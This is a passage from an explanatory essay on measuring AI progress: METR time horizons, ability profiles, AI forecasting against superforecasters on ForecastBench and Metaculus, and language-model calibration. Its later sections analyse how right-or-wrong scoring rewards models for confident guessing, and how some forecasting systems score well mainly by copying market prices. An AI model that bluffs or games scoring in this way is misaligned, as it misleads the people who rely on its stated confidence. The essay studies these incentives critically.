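The last figure sounds absurd for a model that can do hours of work, and it is unreliable. It comes from extrapolating far outside the two figures that determine the curve, and a different curve would give a very different answer. If the model had a constant chance of making a fatal error in each minute of work, as in the simple formula for the Tower of Hanoi, the same 50% horizon would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes. But that formula also gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure, so it doesn't describe Claude Opus 4.5 well either.

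The real curve may be flatter because tasks of the same length differ in what they demand. If a model finds some 20-minute tasks easy and others nearly impossible, its success rate will start to drop on quite short tasks but then fall slowly as tasks get longer. We would expect this pattern if the fifth view is right. An office manager then couldn't assume that a model with a five-hour horizon is safe to leave alone with every one-hour job.

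Measuring a 99% horizon directly would need hundreds of short tasks with almost no mistakes in them, since even a perfect model fails a faulty task.

These figures are out of date. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the same model's 50% horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes on a revised set of tasks, and in March METR corrected its method, which cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If newer models all appeared to level off there, the most likely cause would be a shortage of long tasks.

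Zhou and colleagues have a similar problem because they have very few good questions at level 5 or above. To complete each curve, they assume that success falls to zero by an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the total weight in the calculation. Some of the best models have ability scores above 5, and these scores depend heavily on that assumption. The researchers propose adding harder questions and extending the scales to 10.

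### Who decides what is difficult

Ability scores also depend on the ratings. If a rater rates every logic question one level too high, every model will appear one level better at logic. The agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters makes large errors of this kind less likely, but they all used the same written instructions and could share the same mistake.

The people and GPT-4o also disagreed badly on some questions. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4, perhaps because the people considered it natural science. The meaning of the levels is uncertain too. The 2025 version of the study suggests that a classic test of understanding other minds might be at level 4. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will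 look for it. Most five-year-olds get this right, so it can't be a question that only a few people in 10,000 could answer.

Replacing the rater made little difference to the predictions. They again scored about 84% on familiar tasks when DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rated the questions, and 80% when a much smaller Llama model did. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something real about the questions, although ratings that were all one level too high would predict just as well.

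People also disagree about how many abilities there are. Some statistical studies have found that one to three underlying factors account for most of the differences between models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog*, from Zhou and colleagues' team, calls this inconsistent with the "jaggedness" of models' abilities. But both can be true, just as general fitness explains much of why one decathlete beats another even though each has a worst event. Epoch's index of general ability and a profile of 18 scores can describe the same model, with the index more useful for comparing models and the profile for choosing one for a particular job.

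### A curve that stops moving

A profile describes one model at one time, so researchers have to compare the profiles of successive models to find out whether an ability has a ceiling. Suppose that five generations score 3.0, 3.8, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.5 on some ability. Every model could have a smooth curve, and each new one scores higher than the last, but each gain is half the one before. If this continues, no model will ever pass 4.6.

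Zhou and colleagues found a hint of this pattern when they compared models of different sizes. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest at nearly everything. But the small DeepSeek models, which developers had trained to write out their reasoning, did better at logic than expected for their size. Gains seem to flatten when developers only add size, and a change in training overcame this for logic but not for knowledge.

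## Has forecasting skill stopped at the human level?

By the autumn of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months, after being clearly worse in 2024. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that trained people are already near the limit, AI should now improve little or not at all. But the recent results are also consistent with AI going on to pass the human level, since it would be close to that level for some time on the way.

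### How ForecastBench works

Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are among the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so the answers can't be in their training data.

Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from public statistics. One asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record for the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asks whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score is the average of the two halves' scores.

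The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. One set may have been easier, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's error. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.06 on questions where the market averages 0.05, and forecaster B averages 0.14 on questions where the market averages 0.15. A has the lower Brier score, but B ranks higher because B did better than the market and A did worse.

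Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using questions that several forecasters answered. GPT-4.5 answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison relies on older models that link the two, and each link can add some error. Epoch's index compares models from different years in a similar way.

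### From behind to level

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131.

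The best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close.

The institute had also invited outside teams to enter systems that used any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January 2026. Two outside entries tied for second place behind the superforecasters. One came from xAI, which let its Grok model search the web and run code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The other, from Cassi AI, used a more elaborate harness (the software that gives a model tools, searches and repeated attempts). It broke each question into smaller ones, searched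 for recent news, and combined forecasts from several models.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. Cassi's system was now the best AI entry, with a p-value of 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's entry had a p-value of 0.14. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real.

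The systems and the superforecasters could still differ in skill despite these figures, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gap. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded only that its results are more consistent with parity than with a win for AI. It also warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts gets less reliable as time passes.

On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on a provisional leaderboard. These questions reward looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before, which suits a language model. On market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters for the first time.

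The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December, so the claim of parity still rests on human forecasts that are more than two years old.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied to the July announcement eight days later in *Not So Fast*. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but several of its objections are about facts that anyone can check.

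First, the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024, and AI developers have had two years since then to improve their systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individuals. ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which removes some individual mistakes, but if only one forecaster finds a relevant fact, the median will barely reflect it.

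Good Judgment also objects to the questions. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports results and climate records help a lot with questions like these. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. If AI does better on the market questions because it reads more records, that is still forecasting skill, but it may not carry over to the questions clients ask.

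Luck is a further problem when many systems take the same test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who warned that, with enough attempts, one system would eventually pass the human score by chance. If 20 systems were all slightly worse than superforecasters, and each had an independent 10% chance of scoring above them through luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did so. The true figure is lower because real systems answer many of the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes.

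In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, earlier than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033). So the superforecasters had more doubt about what this score would mean than about whether AI would reach it.

Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may copy the market. On market questions, entrants to the main ForecastBench leaderboard receive a recent market price. Prediction markets are quite accurate, so a model can score well by copying their prices instead of forecasting. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. It gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Cassi used the price too, at least in January. When its forecast differed a lot from the market's,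 another model reviewed it, and this step improved the score by almost 0.01.

Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s.

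That example is weaker than it sounds. The cut happened, so a forecast of 100% had a Brier score of 0 and a forecast of 92% had 0.0064. But if the true chance was 92%, the superforecasters were overconfident and scored better anyway. Telling the difference would take a long record of such forecasts, and the Federal Reserve normally makes only eight of these decisions a year.

### The copier line

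*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) provides a useful baseline by calculating what a forecaster who only repeats the market price would score on ForecastBench. It is an unreviewed forum post written under a pseudonym, but it explains its method in full and links to the code. The figures are from 11 August 2026.

For market questions, the leaderboard turns the adjusted Brier score into an index on which higher is better:

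index = 100 × (1 − √(a + C)).

Here *a* is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, so it is negative for someone who beats the market. *C* is the market's average Brier score over all the market questions, which was 0.0769. A perfect forecaster would have an index of 100, and someone who always said 50% would have about 50.

The market score in this formula uses the price on the day when forecasts are due. Someone who copied that price would have a equal to 0 and an index of 72.26. But the price that entrants see is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score about 0.0076 higher. Copying it gives

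100 × (1 − √(0.0076 + 0.0769)) ≈ 70.93.

Dominus calls this the copier line.

| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the price shown | +0.0076 | 70.93 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 0 | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters (median) | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored at or below 70.93, so most would have done better by copying the market. Dominus ran a stricter test on 527 sets of forecasts and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

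The 442 entries did worse than the market price on the due date, which is newer than the price they were handed. Dominus describes them as worse than the price they were handed, but someone who copied that price would also come out slightly worse in this test. The 204 out of 273, or 75%, is therefore a better guide to how many entries added nothing to the information they had. The entries also come from 33 rounds of questions, so many of the models are old.

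Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters come close to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when each is tested on its own. By Dominus's count, 90 entries could plausibly be as good as the market, and luck alone would make about two of them appear to beat it.

Dominus argues that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had named them before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had already done well on many of the same questions.

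If the two results are real, neither forecaster was just copying market prices. A system that looked up the latest price online could reach an index of 72.26, but Cassi's is more than four points higher. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The prices therefore helped both sides, but they make the gap between them harder to interpret. Cassi's Brier score is better than the superforecasters' by less than 0.005, while the 95% interval for each is more than 0.03 wide.

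To measure how much seeing the market price helps, the institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus calculated that the median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the copier line. These models had no news or search tools, so the result is weak evidence about a system like Cassi's. But it shows that a high score on market questions may come mostly from the market price.

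The market is also an imperfect benchmark because its accuracy can change. If markets were more accurate in 2026 than in 2024, beating them by the same margin would take more skill. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate some prediction markets soon, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If they do, ForecastBench would partly compare AI systems with other AI systems. New human forecasts on the same questions would avoid this problem.

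### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus already makes that kind of comparison in tournaments where AI programs ("bots") and professional forecasters answer some of the same questions at about the same time. The professionals can see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which addresses part of Good Judgment's objection. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

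It then compares a team of ten professionals with a team of ten bots. To choose the bots, it uses their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through good luck on the questions that count. On yes-or-no questions, the score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the human team gave to it. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

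*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for six tournaments. The last column below expresses each score as a single example.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast where the professionals said 70% and were right |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
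| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The first four tournaments showed no clear trend. If anything, the bots seemed to be falling further behind, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. An observer in mid-2025 might have concluded from these scores that AI forecasting had plateaued well below the human level.

The gap between professional forecasters and bots nearly closed in the spring tournament. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 95% interval for the gap of −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 shared questions. Good Judgment had written in July that the professionals were leading every one of these tournaments by a large margin. That was true of the results available then, but the spring analysis didn't come out until September.

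The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots nearly matched their average score because they tended to win by larger margins. Two teams can therefore have similar average scores even when their forecasts are quite different, and these two may have been good at different things.

In the summer the bots were only 0.26 points behind, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so one team may still have been somewhat better than the other. Individual professionals kept more of a lead, with four of the ten beating every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

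A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in the summer, much worse than the team of ten. Averaging helps when the forecasters know different things or make different mistakes, but the weaker bots may have pulled the average in the wrong direction.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest between people and AI systems. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

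This result is easier to explain than a p-value, but it is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals. The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards those who are closest to the truth for longest, which favours entrants who update their forecasts promptly. Bots have an advantage here because they can check the news at any hour, and most people can't.

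Jeffrey Liang built the winning system alone, and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Expensive harnesses may matter less than the language models inside them, though luck could also explain the result of a single contest.

The same caution applies to stories about profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but his company's system did not make the top five in the Cup. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it comes from the extreme end of a large group of traders. It also depended on how much he staked, not just on how accurate his forecasts were.

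### Ranking new ventures

A forecast about a new business seems closer to the choices Knight's manufacturer had to make. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested such forecasts on 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards a product before it exists. The models' training had ended before the projects launched, and the researchers registered all the forecasts before the fundraising closed.

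GPT-5 wrote a summary of each project in about 500 words, leaving out its name and how much it had raised so far. Each of the language models then saw every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons, and picked the one it expected to raise more money. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each won. They also gave pairs to 346 people with management experience and asked three investors with business-school training to rank all 30 projects.

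| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking, and random ranking would average 0 and get half the pairs right. (The paper's introduction gives 60% for the best investor's pairs, but 67% fits the correlation better.)

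The gap between the best model and the managers is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But each manager judged only three pairs, so the managers' combined ranking is built from hundreds of people's separate impressions. The comparison with the best investor is closer to a contest between individuals, and its p-value was 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. It also compares the best of 19 models with the best of three people, which gives the models more chances to do well by luck.

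Not every advanced model did well. The Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking, and a small model from Google's Gemma family beat a larger one. We would expect some surprises like these if each model has its own profile of abilities. But 30 projects are too few to reliably separate models with similar scores.

Csaszar and colleagues present their test as a response to critics such as Felin and Holweg, who think strategy depends on new theories rather than patterns in old data. The result counts against the idea that language models can't predict success where no answer yet exists. It is less clear that they would choose a strategy well. Kickstarter has hosted many projects, so a forecaster can compare a new gadget with earlier ones, as Knight's insurer compares buildings. The models also chose between ideas that people had already come up with. And the test only required them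 to rank projects, so it measured something like resolution, not whether their probabilities were calibrated.

### What a halt would look like

Scores near the human level in two tournaments do not establish a plateau. The strongest evidence would come from a series of contests in which the best AI systems and the best human teams answered the same new questions. If several generations of models improved on other tests but still only matched the human teams in these contests, their forecasting skill would have stopped at the human level.

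The contests would need enough questions. The spring tournament's margin of error was 3.6 points either way, and halving it would take about 400 questions, or four tournaments of that size. Fewer questions would be enough if progress is fast. The bots gained nearly 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and a single tournament would clearly show another gain of that size. The change from spring to summer was one point, with a margin of error of roughly seven, so progress may have slowed sharply or hardly at all.

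The AI systems would also have to forecast without seeing market prices or other people's forecasts. A system that relies on the market will tend to level off near the market's accuracy, and on a chart of its scores that plateau would look just like a ceiling. Better models would not score much higher if they all kept giving the price the same weight.

Even if AI forecasting skill clearly stopped improving at the human level, the cause could be either the limits of the systems or how predictable the world is. Researchers could investigate this by letting people revise the AI's forecasts. If the revisions made the forecasts more accurate, the AI had missed something and was not yet at the limit of what can be predicted. In the venture study, combined human and AI rankings did not beat the best model, but the study was small and its experts were not superforecasters.

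There are some signs that today's systems can still improve. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents can't always read web pages that people can, especially pages that rely on JavaScript. Fixing this would give them more information even if their reasoning didn't improve. According to Astral Codex Ten, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, which suggests that the underlying models are still getting better at forecasting.

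### Forecasts that are harder to check

All these contests are about what will happen, usually within a few months. People making decisions often want to know what will happen *if* they do something, or what will happen decades from now. AI systems that match human forecasters in the contests may not match them on these questions.

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win an election. According to a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand the questions.

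Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked people at the institute whether this weakness would disappear suddenly once a model learned the idea. They expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute was working on a test that should give a better answer within a few months.

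Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a policy. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being bad this year. The opposition party has an 80% chance of winning the election if the economy is bad and a 40% chance if it is good. Whoever wins, the chance of a recession next year is 70% if this year was bad and 20% if it was good.

The chance of a recession if the opposition wins is then

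(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 49%.

If it loses, the same calculation gives 29%. A voter might conclude that the opposition causes recessions, although in this example the winner makes no difference. The opposition tends to win when the economy is already bad.

A causal forecast is meant to isolate the effect of the election. If we compare only the cases in which this year's economy is bad, the chance of a recession is 70% whoever wins. An AI system could repeat this for many other possible causes. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a panel of people but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, according to Astral Codex Ten, but no study shows how well it works. This method could still give the wrong answer if it left out an important cause.

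Such forecasts are hard to score, because only one party wins and nobody sees what would have happened under the other. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game similar to Civilization, because they can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like to see what difference the decision made. Forecasting a game is easier than forecasting a country, but an AI that does much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones in Freeciv may have the same weakness in the real world.

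AI progress is also hard to forecast. Good forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened before, and both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated AI this way. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the forecasts that proved too low. Some experts see these misses as one large error, since different AI skills tend to improve together. Others think this method doesn't suit the subject.

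Forecasts about the distant future are the hardest to test. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check. One study followed human forecasts for 25 years, and a similar study of the AI systems of 2026 would not finish until 2051. Researchers could get an answer sooner by removing all knowledge of recent decades from a model and asking it to forecast that period, but they would have to be sure that nothing from those decades was left in its training data.

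## Do models know when they do not know?

People who rely on a forecast about 2051 cannot check it yet, so they have to trust its stated probability. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rare drug is in a similar position. In both cases, a wrong answer does less harm if the system shows how uncertain the answer is.

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Any one of these answers could pass for something the model knew, but getting a different date each time shows that it was guessing.

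### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from repeated answers, or from what it says.

A language model gives a probability to every token it might write next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure the model's confidence by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". For other questions, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "true" and "false". They can also ask the same question many times and count how many of the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

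All of these methods can mislead. A reasoning model usually settles on an answer in its written working, so it then gives the tokens of its final answer probabilities near 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that these probabilities were far too high for this reason. Sampling repeated answers takes more computation, and a model that repeats the same misconception every time will look certain. A stated percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and the model's training may not have rewarded honest ones.

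Matta and colleagues compared three of these methods on 1,500 factual questions, using a Qwen reasoning model. The calibration error in the table is a typical gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.25 means a gap of about 25 percentage points. AUROC again measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and 50% is chance level.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
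| Stated percentage | 0.778 | 56% |
| Probability of "true" | 0.700 | 60% |
| Agreement among 16 answers | 0.251 | 83% |

The model's stated confidence percentages were nearly useless. When it gave several different answers to the same question, its confidence in them should have added up to 100%. On average the total was off by about 505 points, roughly what six different answers with 100% confidence in each would produce. Agreement was much more informative, although rewording a question changed it by 16 points on average. Matta and colleagues calculated these figures without the cases in which the model declined to answer.

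This model's repeated answers therefore contained much information about what it didn't know, but its stated confidence reflected little of it.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 1%.

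Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right. The second model scores higher, 64 to 60. A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the second, although it made 36 false statements and the first made none.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs three points. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns

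0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6

on average, and the guesser's total falls from 64 to −44. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only if the chance of being right is above t. A three-point penalty sets that threshold at 75%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want test-makers to state the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can use it to decide whether to answer. They want the main benchmarks to do this too, since another specialised hallucination test would do little while those benchmarks still reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scheme might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained falsehoods. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess,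 because the benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search fails.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026.

Human ratings add to the pressure from exam-style scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate models' answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones. Developers use such ratings to train a "reward model", a second program that grades the language model's answers and passes the same preference on to it.

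OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 provide some support for the argument. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were correct, and afterwards the match was worse. But much of that training was based on human ratings, so the result fits the explanation about raters better than the one about exams. A fairer test would change only the reward.

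### KalshiBench

If training teaches models to bluff, they may be overconfident about the future as well as about facts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions resolved in October or November 2025, after the models' training data ended.

Nel measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which averages the same gaps as the calibration part of the Brier score but doesn't square them. The error ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran with extended reasoning and used over three times as many tokens as any other model. About 40% of the events happened, so always forecasting 40% would have given a Brier score of 0.24. Claude scored 0.227, and the other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433. Nel concluded that most of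 the models were worse than the base rate and that extra reasoning hurts calibration.

The design of the test undermines both conclusions. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". A model that answers "no" should therefore give a figure below 50%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions, but 299 of its 300 figures were 50% or higher, so it was evidently giving its confidence in its own answer. When it answered "no" with 90% confidence, the test recorded a 90% forecast that the event would happen. If the event didn't happen, the Brier score for that question was 0.81 instead of 0.01.

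Nel's own tables show that most of the other models did this too.

| Model | "Yes" answers | Figures of 50% or more | Reported calibration error | Average confidence in own answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 74% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 74% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 82% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79% | 67% |
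| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80% | 65% |

The second and third columns should nearly match, but they do only for Claude, which was also the only model to beat the base rate. The reported errors therefore partly measure whether a model followed an awkward instruction. Failing to follow it is a different fault from overconfidence, but still a real one, since anyone who took GPT-5.2's figures at face value would have been badly misled.

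The last two columns give a fairer comparison. All five models were still overconfident, by 5 to 16 percentage points on average. When they were more than 90% sure of their own answers, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. But Qwen3 is now the worst, slightly worse than GPT-5.2. The models also differ in much more than how long they reason, so testing whether reasoning hurts calibration would require running the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

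Nobody seems to have published KalshiBench results for the models of mid to late 2026. The Metaculus tournaments provide indirect evidence, because their scoring rule heavily penalizes overconfidence. Someone who says 95% about events that have a 70% chance will score about 32 points less per question, on average, than someone who says 70%. In summer 2026 the team of bots was only 0.26 points behind the professionals, so it can't have been nearly that overconfident. However, each of the team's forecasts combined ten bots, which tends to cancel out individual overconfidence, and the bots' developers may have corrected the models' raw probabilities.

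### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a checkable reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the exams do. Damani and colleagues had a model state its confidence, q, along with each answer, and changed the reward to

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score. A right answer at 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong answer at 100% loses 1. A wrong answer at 0% earns 0.

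If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The model gets its highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right, p. That score is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If p is 10%, a guess stated with 10% confidence scores 0.01 on average, and the same guess stated with certainty scores −0.80.

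Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The choice of scoring rule also matters, because with a logarithmic score instead, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science.

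| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These add up to 1, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every question. Its AUROC was 50%, which means its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The new reward removed nearly all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

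Telling a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less. When the researchers asked the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. This may be why the instruction to "be calibrated" in Nel's prompt didn't prevent overconfidence.

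A similar method seems to work for forecasts. Lightning Rod's *Foresight 32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* reports that reinforcement learning cut a model's calibration error on prediction-market questions from 19.2% to 6.0%. The model's Brier score improved from 0.253, slightly worse than always saying 50%, to 0.199, but the market still did better at 0.170. These figures come from Lightning Rod, which developed the system.

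### New kinds of question

The gains carried over only partly to the six other sets. Damani and colleagues' method halved the untrained model's calibration error there, to 21 points, which is still too large for a doctor to ignore. The trained model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 68% of the time, compared with 54% for the untrained model. It could also still give high confidence to two contradictory answers. When the researchers trained the model on maths instead, its calibration error was 10 points on maths and 25 on other subjects.

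Later studies found worse cases. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained a similar small model on trivia with a reward based only on the Brier score. They fixed its answers in advance so that it couldn't improve its score by giving wrong ones. Training cut its calibration error on trivia from 42% to 16%, but left its calibration error on grade-school maths about the same, at 33%.

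Jenane and colleagues got better results by measuring how much the model's answers varied when it was asked the same question repeatedly, converting that spread into a chance of being wrong, and training the model to state this figure. Calibration error fell to 7% on trivia and 3% on maths, but the model was no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones than the version trained with the Brier reward. They tested only one model and one new subject.

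In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on maths using Damani and colleagues' reward. The model was well calibrated on other maths problems, but its calibration error was 0.730 on a set of factual questions.

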